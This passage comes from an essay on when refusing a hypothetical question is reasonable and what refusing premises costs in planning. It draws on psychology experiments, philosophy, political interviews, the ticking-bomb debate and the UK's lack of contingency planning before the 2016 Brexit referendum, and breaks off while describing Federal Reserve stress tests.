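In a later experiment, researchers challenged some values but not others. The share of challenged values that people called absolute fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for unchallenged values barely changed. People evidently didn't look for exceptions they hadn't been asked about.

Low risks had a larger effect. Participants acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said they would reject the wheat if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet when its benefits were certain, these participants approved it 43% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% if the chance was one in ten.

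Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. People usually accepted the premise, but when both programmes served protected values, they said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither did. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they didn't think it would be immoral to sacrifice either one.

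Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" overstates the weakness, since about nine in ten survived the first challenge. Baron and Leshner themselves suggest that people who accept a risk of one in ten million may be treating it as zero. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found that people with strong protected values about the environment made the same choices whether outcomes were described positively or negatively, while the wording easily swayed those with few such values. Still, it is worth asking someone who says "never" to look for an exception of their own. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people who found one gave up the absolute rule 40% of the time, compared with 5% for those who didn't.

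### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People can also dislike a premise because of the policy they expect to follow from it. Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) tested whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific estimate of future global warming and a proposed remedy. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate when the remedy was taxes or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology sold on the free market. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives the figures as 17% and 64%. In both accounts, Republicans were much more likely to accept the estimate when it came with the free-market remedy, although the choice of remedy has no bearing on whether the estimate is correct.

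Other experiments in the series support the same explanation. The Bangor Daily News describes one involving only Republicans, in which those with especially strong free-market views were more likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings about air pollution when the remedies suited those views. Another found the effect on the left, where supporters of gun control were more sceptical about violence by intruders when the suggested answer was to loosen gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today, in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

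People who refuse a premise on these grounds reason that if A would lead to C, and C is unwelcome, then A is false. That resembles a valid argument, but the valid one requires C to be false. For example, someone may hate carbon taxes and think that serious warming would lead to one, but their dislike of the tax is not evidence against the warming.

A less damning interpretation is that readers who see a scientific claim next to a policy they distrust may suspect that the writer chose the claim to sell the policy, and reasonably trust the writer less. The experiments don't fully separate this suspicion from wishful thinking. All of these results come from one pair of researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

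Either way, the obvious remedy is to ask about the problem separately from the policy. A questioner could say, "Leave aside what the government should do. How much warming do you expect?" The same approach is worth trying with someone who hears a question about very capable AI as an argument for higher taxes.

### Morally deviant stories

In 1757 David Hume noticed that readers of old books easily forgive mistaken beliefs about the world, but struggle to enter into moral views they reject. Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance. In the usual example, from Kendall Walton, a story states that Giselda killed her baby and was right to do so because it was a girl. Readers accept that she killed the baby, and might accept that everyone in her village approved. But they don't accept that she was right, even in the story, and tend to conclude that the narrator has horrible opinions.

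Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers in this position are unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine what the author asks. They suspect that the author wants them to apply the story's moral view to real life. She didn't think the claim's impossibility was the problem, because readers will go along with impossible things. To show this, she wrote a fable in which God punishes some arrogant mathematicians by decreeing that twelve is no longer the sum of two primes.

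Other philosophers think readers *can't* imagine that Giselda was right to kill. Whether a killing is right depends on facts such as who died and why, and the story has already supplied them. The author can't then make it right just by saying so. Stephen Yablo made the point with a story about children on a treasure hunt who need to find an oval. They pick up a five-fingered maple leaf, and the narrator says it is the oval they were looking for. Readers reject this too, although it raises no moral question. Gendler's explanation doesn't work for the leaf, so unwillingness can't fully explain why readers refuse.

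The experiments complicate both views. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada reported in 2014 that resistance depends on genre. People were more willing to accept a morally deviant claim in an Aztec myth than in a police drama. Gendler could reply that nobody suspects a myth of preaching to them, while her opponents could reply that a myth changes the underlying facts, since its gods may really need a sacrifice. In 2018 Hanna Kim, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart found that whether a claim was moral or of another kind made only a marginal difference. The particular content mattered more, so the difficulty may have less to do with morality than Hume thought.

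Very few policy questions require anything like this. People can accept the premise "Suppose firms replaced most of their clerks" and still think it would be a disgrace. They don't need to picture it vividly either. A reader who can't enter into a story where Giselda was right can still suppose that she was and work out what follows, for example that her neighbours would be wrong to punish her.

### Anscombe's refusal

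The best-known defence of refusing a premise on moral grounds is in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), by the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She attacked the view that any action might be right if its consequences were good enough. Her example was arranging for a court to execute an innocent person. If someone really thinks in advance that this might be an option, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

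When Anscombe read the paper aloud, someone in the audience asked her to suppose that a government had to execute an innocent man because its enemies would otherwise start a war with hydrogen bombs. She replied in a footnote that it would be strange to have much hope of preventing a war by giving in to people who made such a demand. She also complained that cases like this assume only two courses are open. Participants have the same doubts about the man on the footbridge. Both doubts are sensible in a real crisis, but neither addresses what would be right if the execution were certain to prevent the war and nothing else would.

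Her refusal makes more sense as a claim about character, that a person does harm just by treating some questions as open. Tetlock and colleagues put the idea as "To compare is to destroy". On this view, a man who calculates the price at which he would betray a friend has already become a worse friend, even if the price is enormous.

But a person can consider a case without treating the answer as open. They can suppose that the execution would prevent the war and answer, "It would still be murder." Anscombe was in a good position to say this, because a rule that forbids killing the innocent whatever the consequences already covers cases where the consequences are dreadful. Her remark is about people who haven't made up their minds, and it gives someone who has decided no reason to avoid the question. The experiment about Robert suggests that such an answer would do little harm to her standing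 with an audience that shared her values, since people thought best of him when he chose the boy without hesitating.

Being unsure of the answer doesn't make someone corrupt, but it does give them more to lose by thinking aloud, so the questioner has reason to ask in private or explain what the case is for.

### Herman Kahn and nuclear war

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, asked people to suppose that nuclear war had happened. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of possible outcomes for the United States, ranging from two million dead and an economic recovery of one year to 160 million dead and a recovery of a century. In the caption, Kahn asks whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought that in many of these cases they wouldn't, and that the government should therefore prepare shelters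 and plans to make the less severe outcomes more likely.

The mathematician James Newman reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in 1961 and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply. The editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined, writing that he saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable. Kahn made the phrase the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). There he said he was tempted to ask people who complained about his icy rationality, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He also compared his critics to respectable Victorians who wouldn't discuss forced prostitution, and whose silence he thought had helped it continue.

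Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, write that communities tend to see anyone who questions their sacred values as stupid or ill-intentioned. Newman's review fits that description. It also fits Tetlock's finding that people are angrier the longer someone spends on a forbidden comparison, since Kahn had put deaths and economic recovery side by side in a book of more than 600 pages. Yet almost everyone who thinks about the comparison in Kahn's table accepts that two million deaths would be a catastrophe and that 160 million would be far worse. A government that refuses to distinguish the two outcomes has no reason to prefer a plan that leads to two million deaths over one that leads to 160 million.

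People also confused Kahn's examples with his proposals. He described a Doomsday Machine, a device that would automatically destroy all human life if the Soviet Union attacked. Kahn used it to argue that we shouldn't judge a weapon by deterrence alone, because this one would be a superb deterrent and yet nobody should build it. Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and many viewers took its title character to be partly based on Kahn.

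Some of Kahn's hostile critics supposed what he asked them to suppose, but disagreed with him about what would happen next. Kahn was also recommending policies, including a large civil defence programme and forces that could make a threat to strike first believable. Some of these critics replied that shelters would save far fewer people than he expected. Others argued that building them would make the Soviet Union fear an attack, or make American leaders readier to risk one.

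## Good reasons to refuse a hypothetical

Some of Kahn's critics accepted the premise of a nuclear war for the sake of argument and still objected to his plans. But people sometimes have good reason not to answer a hypothetical at all. The question may be a trap, or supposing the premise may change what they believe about the real world. The premise may also leave out the facts needed to answer the question, or be too remote to be worth anyone's time.

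### Questions that are traps

On 7 November 2025, the opposition politician Katsuya Okada asked Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, about a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi's Taiwan Remark Not Included in Prepared Documents*, her officials had written that she would refrain from answering hypothetical questions on the subject. She answered anyway, saying that if China used warships and military force, it "could be a situation posing an existential threat to the country". Those words mattered because, under a 2015 law, Japan may use force if an attack on it or a close ally threatens its survival, according to Michigan Public's *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025).

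China demanded a retraction and warned its citizens not to visit Japan. Takaichi refused to retract her answer but promised not to comment on specific scenarios again. The promise did little to calm China, according to RUSI's *Japan’s Stance on Taiwan’s Security is Good for the Status Quo*. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reported that China had been restricting exports of critical minerals to Japan since late 2025, hurting carmakers and other industries. A year after her answer, Japanese manufacturers were still worried about supplies of minerals such as gallium, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026).

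Takaichi defended her remarks by saying, "I answered as much as I could to what was asked" (Jiji Press, *Taiwan Remarks Merely Response to Question*). She hadn't predicted an attack, and her conditional may well have been correct. But when a head of government says what her country might do in a war, other governments take it as policy. A question about what someone would do, unlike one about what would happen, can be a request for a promise. Japan had kept its promise vague on purpose. Adam Liff, a professor of international relations, told Michigan Public that successive leaders had tried to deter China by showing that Japan has a stake in Taiwan without committing it to any particular action.

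Not everyone thinks she made a mistake. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Japan's position on Taiwan is good for Asian security. The German Marshall Fund's *Japan's Takaichi Stands Firm on Taiwan* notes that her view was neither new nor surprising, but suggests that she may not have foreseen the consequences of answering so specifically. Okada doesn't seem to have been setting a trap, since he had written beforehand that a prime minister shouldn't discuss such situations casually, but an honest question can do the same damage. Refusing to answer it in public need not have left Japan any less prepared, because her officials could still have planned privately for an attack.

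Politicians face a milder version of this problem in interviews. In *Answers and evasions*, the sociologist Steven Clayman studied more than 100 news interviews from the United States and Britain. He describes how opponents can use a frank answer against a politician, as when the Conservatives exploited a careless reply by the Labour leader Neil Kinnock about nuclear weapons in the 1987 election. But when a politician evades a question, journalists repeat it and then run clips of the refusal, and viewers suspect that the politician has something to hide.

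In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, panellists kept asking Dan Quayle what he would do if he had to take over as president. He had no good reason to avoid this hypothetical, because taking over is the most important thing a vice president might have to do. Frustrated at hearing the question for the third time, he compared his experience to John F. Kennedy's, and his opponent, Lloyd Bentsen, told him that he was no Jack Kennedy (The Christian Science Monitor, *1988 vice presidential debate Dan Quayle vs. Lloyd Bentsen*). News coverage often treats a single moment as if it summed up a whole debate (Clayman, 1995, *Defining moments, presidential debates, and the dynamics of quotability*).

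Politicians avoid a lot of questions. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of five studies by the psychologist Peter Bull, who found that politicians gave clear replies to 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, while other people did so for 70% to 89%. These rates cover questions of every kind, and politicians probably get more hostile ones, so the gap doesn't measure how honest they are.

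In 1993 Bull and Mayer listed the ways British politicians fail to reply to questions, and Lokajová (2012) later applied the list to American interviews in *Communicative strategies of politicians in interaction*. The list includes ten ways of attacking a question, such as objecting that it rests on a false premise, offers a false choice, or is hypothetical. A politician who objects to a false premise or a false choice identifies a fault that the interviewer could correct. Calling a question hypothetical only describes what kind of question it is, so the politician still needs to explain why this particular hypothetical is a bad one.

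An open refusal is better than a disguised one because the audience at least knows that it hasn't had an answer. Thomas and colleagues had three people classify answers from interviews with US presidents. The three almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or an open refusal, with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.65 when they had to tell clear replies from ambiguous ones.

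The manner of refusing matters too. Clayman describes a Labour politician, Peter Shore, who was asked whether he would serve in a cabinet committed to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Shore refused to answer and gave no reason, which Clayman thinks can come across as extremely hostile. The US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin had more success with a question about interest rates. He said that his policy for three and a half years had been not to comment on what markets would do. This made the refusal less personal and discouraged follow-up questions. The policy was also sensible, because traders might have acted on anything he said.

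The US Supreme Court's guide for counsel tells advocates to answer a hypothetical on the facts given, because the justice already knows that the facts of the case are different. They can point out the differences afterwards. These questions are often traps. Kevin Russell, who frequently appears before the Court, says in IMLA's *The Supreme Court and Hypothetical Questions* (2013) that justices are "not so much trying to get an answer from you" as trying to expose a flaw. But answering is safer for an advocate than for a politician, because the people who will decide the case hear the whole answer, while a broadcaster may air only ten seconds of a politician's interview.

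Expert witnesses have less freedom than advocates. A lawyer may ask a medical expert to assume certain facts and say what would follow, then present the answer to the jury as the expert's view of the actual case. *The Whole Truth?* (Szczyrbak, 2023) quotes the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's complaint that such questions have "artificially clamped the mouth of the expert witness". Wigmore was right about the danger, but it comes from cutting the answer short. If the witness can add that the actual facts are different and explain why that matters, the jury learns both what would follow from the lawyer's assumptions and why they don't apply.

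### Does imagining something make it seem likelier?

The day before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, people who had imagined a good season for a college football team became more optimistic about its chances than people who had imagined a bad one.

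In a 1991 review of this research, Derek Koehler argued that to imagine or explain an event, people temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence accordingly, and that some of this interpretation stays with them afterwards. This is compatible with the finding by Aina and colleagues that people who merely suppose a fact adjust their estimates too little. That finding concerns what people think would follow from a supposition, whereas Carroll measured what people believed about the event itself once they had stopped supposing it. Someone could make both mistakes, underestimating what capable AI would do to wages and also becoming a little too confident that it will arrive.

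Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about symptoms that were hard to picture came to think they were less likely to catch it. A scenario may therefore leave people too worried if it is vivid, or reassure them if it is vague.

Hypothetical questions may also influence choices. In 2001 Gavan Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv asked students how their eating habits would change if scientists found that cakes and pastries were much healthier than people thought. No such finding existed, but students who had considered the question were more likely to choose cake over fruit salad soon afterwards. Political campaigns try something similar with "push polls", in which callers ask voters how they would feel if they learned that a candidate had done something disgraceful. The caller never has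 to claim that the candidate did it, and it is reasonable for the voter to hang up.

The cake result needs more caution than the others. Psychologists have tried to repeat many experiments in which a subtle prompt changed later behaviour, and have often failed. Daniel Effron's 2018 studies of political falsehoods were much larger, with 2,783 participants. He told Americans that certain claims were false, then asked some of them to consider how the claims could have been true. For the false claim that Donald Trump's inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's, the prompt was that it might have done so in better weather. People who considered such prompts were less harsh in condemning falsehoods that suited their politics, even though they still knew the claims were false.

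*In Defense of Weird Hypotheticals* (Spellman, 2021) describes a similar pattern in a study of an imaginary lawsuit. A bus from either the Blue Bus Company or the Grey Bus Company has run over a dog, and there is an 80% chance that it was a blue bus. Some participants read that the tyre tracks matched eight of ten blue buses and two of ten grey ones. Others read that the tracks partly matched one bus from each company, and that an investigator was 80% sure it was the blue one. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus hit the dog at about 80%, but the first group found it easier to imagine a grey bus hitting the dog and were less likely to find against the Blue Bus Company.

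Szczyrbak cites research by Catellani and colleagues, who found that describing what one person could have done differently makes that person seem more responsible for what happened. A lawyer could therefore influence whom jurors blame by choosing which alternatives they imagine.

The worry about imagining is justified, but it is usually a reason to imagine more cases. Koehler's review suggests that people become less overconfident when they also explain how the opposite might happen. Before spending an hour supposing that AI can do most office work, someone could write down how likely she thinks it is, then afterward also imagine a future in which it can't. Refusing makes more sense when someone else controls the questions and has a reason to leave out the alternatives, as a push pollster does.

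### The ticking bomb

In one hypothetical, police have captured a terrorist who knows where a bomb is hidden. The bomb will soon kill thousands of people, and he will reveal its location only under torture. Many people say the police should torture him, and some conclude that the law should allow torture in emergencies.

The philosopher David Luban calls the ticking-bomb story "intellectual fraud", and Henry Shue, another philosopher, calls it "badly misleading". Wright (2023) summarizes their objections and those of other critics in *Thought Experiments in the Law*. The story assumes that the police have the right man, that he knows where the bomb is, and that he will tell the truth in time. Real captives may be innocent or lie, and a real terrorist's friends may move the bomb once they hear of his arrest. One critic says the history of counter-terrorism contains no verified case that comes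 close to the story.

In a 2005 article, Shue divided these distortions into two kinds. The story adds favourable features that are rare in reality, such as certainty about the captive. It also leaves out unfavourable ones, above all the institution that torture requires. Somebody has to train the torturers and decide whom they may torture, and the organisation that does this will still exist after the bomb is found.

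Shue had already answered the question in 1978. He conceded that torture might be justifiable in some of the rarefied situations that people can imagine, but denied that this was a reason to change the law, because a law applies to all the cases that officials will believe are emergencies. The story is a fair challenge to someone who says that torture would be wrong in every possible case, but it is a poor guide to legislation because it leaves out the facts about mistakes and institutions, which are most of what lawmakers have to weigh.

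Wright, a law professor, goes much further. He accepts that students and advocates must go along with hypotheticals, but thinks everyone else should generally fight them first and look for insights later. He has some good arguments. People fill in the gaps of a short story differently, so they may believe they are discussing one case when they are discussing several. They also never find out whether their answers were wise, as they might after a real decision.

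Wright's treatment of a famous legal puzzle shows where this advice works and where it doesn't. In 1949 Lon Fuller imagined five explorers trapped in a cave without enough food. They kill and eat one of the group, and after their rescue the four survivors face a death sentence for murder. Wright objects that they would have died of thirst within days, and that rescuers could surely have drilled a hole for a water pipe. Fuller could answer both objections by adding a stream to the cave.

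Wright's other objection is much better. He borrows David Hume's idea that rules of justice make sense only where people have enough to live on if they cooperate. The explorers didn't, so perhaps no court had the authority to judge them. Wright reaches this, his most interesting point, by accepting the premise of the cave and asking what follows from such extreme scarcity. He is therefore answering Fuller's question, and one of Fuller's imaginary judges also considers the same conclusion.

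Spellman, a lawyer and psychologist, defends bare hypotheticals on different grounds. She was replying to the evidence scholar Ronald Allen, but her argument also applies to criticism of the ticking bomb. She agrees that people overuse a few simple stories, and that the answer to any one of them reveals almost nothing about how people reason. But she argues that we can learn how they reason by changing one detail at a time and seeing when the answers change.

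Her main example is another version of the bus lawsuit. Gary Wells told some participants that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the traffic on the road, and only 8% of them would have made it pay for the dog. He told others that an official had recorded a blue bus nearby shortly before the accident, and that such records were right about the colour 80% of the time. Of this group, 67% would have made the company pay. Both groups thought there was about an 80% chance that a blue bus was responsible, so the people who let the company off understood the statistics but wanted evidence about this particular bus. In a different study, telling people that the company owned 99.9% of the buses raised the share who held it liable from 30% to only 63%.

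The ticking bomb could be treated the same way. Suppose there is only a 50% chance, or a 5% chance, that the captive knows where the bomb is. Suppose the police torture three innocent captives for every guilty one. People who approve of torture in the original story will change their minds at different points, and those points are far more relevant to a law than their first answer. If a critic can name the missing fact, somebody can usually add it to the question.

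### Where would you buy steaks?

In a 2014 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked where you would buy steaks if you shopped only at stores whose names begin with Q. He thought most people would say that this will never happen and so they don't care, and he thought they were right. Planning for an unlikely event takes about as much effort as planning for a likely one, but the plan for the unlikely event will probably never be used.

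This was awkward for Caplan, who often uses bizarre hypotheticals himself, such as whether a million farmers stuck in Antarctica would make the rest of the world richer by moving somewhere warmer. He answered that hypotheticals can also make an idea clearer by removing the complications of real life. The farmers can grow very little on the ice and would have plenty to sell if they moved, so the example shows how migrants can enrich people who never move, even though nobody needs a contingency plan for it. The question about steaks neither helps anyone plan nor makes an idea clearer.

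Caplan's distinction is sound, but a hypothetical meant to clarify can fail to do so. The Antarctic example shows that migration *can* enrich other people. Someone who opposes immigration because of housing shortages could accept this and see no reason to change his mind.

Several of Caplan's readers thought that the complications he wanted to remove were essential to the question. He had also asked how many foreigners you would have to be able to save before choosing them over one American. Michael Waldman replied that he might value all lives about equally and still think that trying to save foreigners works badly in practice. Any number he gave would then misrepresent his views on policy. Another reader, Julien Couvreur, suggested giving one answer for the imaginary case and another for the real one, and explaining what makes the difference, as Shue does with the ticking bomb.

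One commenter had a better hypothetical than any of Caplan's. When Texas was considering a law requiring voters to show photo ID, he had asked its supporters how many eligible voters they would be willing to lose to stop one fraudulent vote. None would answer. When he repeated the story under Caplan's post, someone replied, "at least 1000". The commenter was pleased, because they could now discuss whether that trade-off was reasonable and, separately, how many voters the law would actually turn away.

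Lack of time is a good reason to decline, and a minister dealing with an emergency shouldn't stop to consider a hypothetical about farmers in Antarctica. But people often spend longer explaining why they won't answer than they would have spent answering. Two of Caplan's readers answered even the useless question about steaks. One named QFC, a grocery chain in the American Northwest. The other said "Nowhere; I'm a vegetarian", and estimated that answering took him ten seconds.

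### Telling a fair refusal from an evasion

When someone refuses a hypothetical, it helps to ask first whether they could say what would follow if the premise were true. An honest "I don't know" counts as an answer, and the answer can stay private. Japanese officials, for example, could have worked out what an attack on Taiwan would mean and kept it to themselves. Someone who has never considered what would follow may still have a good reason to refuse, but they can't claim that the answer would make no difference.

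An objection about relevance, like Shue's point that one imaginary emergency can't justify a law, is also fair when the person can name a difference between the imaginary case and the real one and explain why it matters. An objection about detail matters only if the detail would change the answer. Having water wouldn't change whether the explorers were guilty of murder, but whether the captive knows anything about a bomb does affect whether torturing him could save anyone.

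The objection that an event is unlikely is the easiest to misuse. It can be a good reason to put off making a plan, but it doesn't show what would happen if the event occurred.

A person who fears a trap may find the hypothetical relevant, detailed and likely enough, but worry about how others will use their answer. Changing the question won't help much. It might help to ask in private, or to agree in advance that nobody will quote the answer without its premise.

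When asked about AI and wages, the official mentioned earlier says she doesn't deal in hypotheticals. She might explain that her department has studied the possibility, but that newspapers would report any figure she gave as a forecast. That is a fair reason to refuse, and the questioner could ask to see the study or talk off the record. If she says only that AI will never be able to do most office work, he could ask which of her department's plans would fail if she were wrong.

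## What refusing a premise costs in planning and policy

The official may find that all of her department's plans would fail if she is wrong about AI. That alone doesn't oblige her to write new ones, because plans take staff time and most are never needed. Whether another plan is worth having depends on how much work it would take, how much it would help, and how likely she is to need it.

### When preparing is worth the cost

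Suppose a town depends on a bridge that might close. For £1 million, the council could build a ferry landing, which would save local businesses £20 million if the bridge did close. If the probability of closure is p, the landing saves £20 million × p on average. That is more than it costs if p is greater than 1/20, or 5%. In general, it pays to prepare when:

p × (loss avoided) > cost of preparing

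The loss avoided is only the damage that preparing would prevent. If the closure would cost the town £100 million and the landing would save £20 million of that, the council should use £20 million in the calculation. A council that could not cope with a large loss might reasonably prepare at a probability somewhat below 5%.

One councillor may put the probability of closure at 10% and another at 60%, but both should vote for the landing, because on these figures it is worth building at any probability above 5%. An opponent has to argue that the probability is lower than that, or that the figures for the cost or the saving are wrong. Saying that the bridge probably won't close is not enough. By the same test, Caplan's question about steaks isn't worth planning for, because a plan for shopping only at stores whose names begin with Q would save almost nothing.

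A council that refuses to consider the closure in effect sets p to zero. At that probability, even a £1 preparation that would save £20 million isn't worthwhile. The refusal also prevents the council from finding out its threshold. To learn that a landing would save £20 million, somebody has to suppose that the bridge is closed and work out what would happen to the shops. A councillor who calls the closure too unlikely to plan for without doing this doesn't know whether the threshold is 5% or 50%.

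The council could also wait and spend the £1 million on the landing only if the bridge closes. Suppose some businesses would fail during construction, so that a late landing would save only £15 million. On average, waiting gains £14 million × p, while building now gains £20 million × p minus £1 million. Building now is better if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. If workers could put up the landing overnight and save the full £20 million, the council should always wait. If they could never build it once the bridge had closed, perhaps because the heavy machinery has to cross the bridge, the threshold would be 5% again. Lead time, the time a measure takes to put in place, can therefore matter as much as the probability.

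Preparing for a closure is also different from acting as if it had happened. Suppose running ferries from today would cost £10 million and save the same £20 million if the bridge closed. Running them would make sense only if the probability of closure were above 50%. A councillor who puts it at 10% can vote to build the landing and still vote against running ferries.

### The 2016 referendum

On 23 June 2016, British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.89% to 48.11%. The government had called the referendum and campaigned to remain. Its official position was that there would be no contingency planning for a vote to leave, apart from Treasury work on financial stability, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017). By contrast, in 1975, when Britain first voted on whether to stay in the European Community,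 the Cabinet Office led a "fairly intensive" programme of planning, which covered how long withdrawal would take, what it would cost, and what would happen to tariffs and farm subsidies.

Ministers chose not to plan for Brexit before the 2016 referendum. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, told MPs that the government had discussed contingency planning before the campaign began (Civil Service World's *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*). He said he saw no need for plans because leaving could take years (BuzzFeed's *Foreign Secretary Says He Didn't "See The Need" For Brexit Contingency Plans*). He also feared that opponents, who had already called his warnings about leaving scaremongering, would see a leaked plan as an unwarranted intervention in the campaign.

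Oliver Letwin, the minister who prepared for Brexit immediately after the vote, gave another reason. In *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016), a transcript of his evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee, he argues that only the prime minister and cabinet who would conduct the negotiations could choose the strategy. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, pointed out that the prime minister, David Cameron, had promised to stay in office whatever the result. Letwin replied that Cameron had not stayed.

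The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016), published on 20 July, that the decision "amounted to gross negligence" (quoted in Foster, 2016, *Brexit*, Civil Service World). The MPs said the decision had increased uncertainty in Britain and among its international partners, and made the new government's task "substantially more difficult". A separate committee on national security accused ministers of putting political interests first.

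Hammond's fear of leaks was reasonable, and the risk of a leak should count against preparing. But a leak would have hurt the Remain campaign, while being unprepared would hurt the whole country. The financial cost was small. Letwin said that moving civil servants and hiring some outsiders cost so little, compared with the importance of the work, that nobody had suggested a budget limit. Hammond must also have thought the stakes were high, since he had spent the campaign warning about the consequences of leaving. His better argument was that departments could plan after the vote, because Britain would remain an EU member for years.

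The authorities did prepare for the reaction of financial markets, which would come within hours. In March 2016 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged the referendum to be the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability. The same month, the Bank's *Additional Indexed Long-Term Repo Operations* (2016) announced three extra auctions at which banks could borrow from the Bank in the weeks around the vote. Banks also placed enough collateral with it in advance to borrow more than £250 billion, according to minutes published by the UK government. On the morning after the vote, the Bank's governor announced that this money was available (Carney (2016), in *Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England*).

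The Bank did all this without predicting that Britain would leave. Carney (2016), in *Uncertainty, the economy and policy*, explains that its May economic forecast assumed a vote to remain, by convention. Its contingency plans assumed a vote to leave because they were for use if the forecast's assumption proved wrong. The Bank also kept preparing separate from acting. It arranged to lend the money and left banks to decide whether they needed it. It waited until after the vote to extend the auctions to the end of September and to hold an extra capital requirement at zero, which raised banks' capacity to lend by up to £150 billion (Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2016)).

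The pound still fell 9% by 27 June, and the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, fell 14% (Bank of England, 2016). Investors had learned that Britain was going to leave and revalued British assets accordingly. The Bank's aim was to keep people able to trade and borrow while prices adjusted, rather than to prevent the falls. On 5 July, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report Q&A* (2016), Carney said that markets had "functioned pretty well".

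### The cost of the missing plans

The lack of planning did the most harm where the work had a long lead time. The EU had negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf, so the government had few trade negotiators of its own. Twelve days after the vote, Letwin told the committee that Britain needed "a new cadre" of them, but he couldn't say how many people his unit would have to bring in from outside. He thought the business department had 43 people working on trade policy. The environment department, which had only about 2,000 staff, went on to recruit 1,300 people a year for at least two years, according to Civil Service World's *Ten years on from the vote to leave the EU*. Hiring all these people before a vote that might go the other way would have been wasteful, but the government could have drawn up a list of the jobs with little effort.

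Letwin's unit left the negotiating strategy to the next prime minister, as he rightly said it had to. It spent the summer assembling a team, collecting facts about tariffs, and setting out options on matters such as police cooperation and science funding. He insisted that none of this work would prejudge any decision. If so, officials could have done much of it before the vote, whoever was going to be prime minister.

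Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, disagreed that he could have done much more. His evidence is in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016). Parliament had required the government to publish papers on the alternatives to EU membership, so officials had already studied arrangements such as Canada's trade deal with the EU. In the last four weeks of the campaign, senior officials also read Leave campaigners' proposals and held an away-day, where they discussed creating a separate trade department. Heywood didn't think Cameron knew about the away-day. But he wouldn't call any of this contingency planning, because there was no agreed version of Brexit to plan for.

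He had a point. Shortly before the vote, the Leave campaign published a list of priorities, and Heywood said very little of it happened. In a BBC documentary ten years later, Boris Johnson, who had led the campaign, said it had no plan "because we didn't think it was our job to have a plan" (Authers (2026), in *Brexit Was Only as Good as Its Plan… Oh, Wait*). "Suppose Britain votes to leave" was another premise with a hidden "or", since Britain might then stay close to the EU's single market, sign a deal like Canada's, or trade without any deal. Civil servants couldn't have settled which of these the country wanted by planning better, but they could have begun with what any version would need, such as negotiators and detailed knowledge of tariffs.

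The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee heard Heywood's defence and still found "no adequate reason" for the refusal to prepare. It recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes in future referendums. This would also largely solve Hammond's problem, because if everyone knows that officials have to write two plans, nobody can tell from a leaked plan which result ministers expect. Politicians may resist the idea, because Heywood found them very reluctant to put their names to two scenarios even-handedly. He said ministers' instructions were even stricter before the Scottish independence referendum of 2014, when officials did no work at all to prepare for a vote for independence.

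The 2016 decision doesn't explain all the later failures. By March 2017 a new government was threatening to leave the EU without a deal, and the Foreign Affairs Committee found no evidence of serious planning for that either (Regulation Tomorrow (2017)). The responsible minister had told Parliament the subject was so complex that any assessment would be guesswork, according to Brick Court Chambers (2017), a group of barristers. But a rough guess is often enough to show that a probability is above 5%. Fourteen months before Britain was due to leave, when those ministers had had about a year and a half to catch up, another committee still found departments "too slow" in their practical preparations, as The Sunday Post reported.

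Cameron had considered the premise that Britain would leave the EU, but he made the mistake of not letting his officials make full use of it. In *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, Lidington (2026) recalls a meeting before the vote at which Cameron correctly warned that leaving would occupy the government and Parliament for five to ten years.

### Bank stress tests

Large American banks don't have the option of refusing a premise. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether they could survive a recession that it describes as hypothetical. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains the process, which works roughly like this:

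1. The Fed writes a scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on.
2. Each bank supplies data on its finances and risks.
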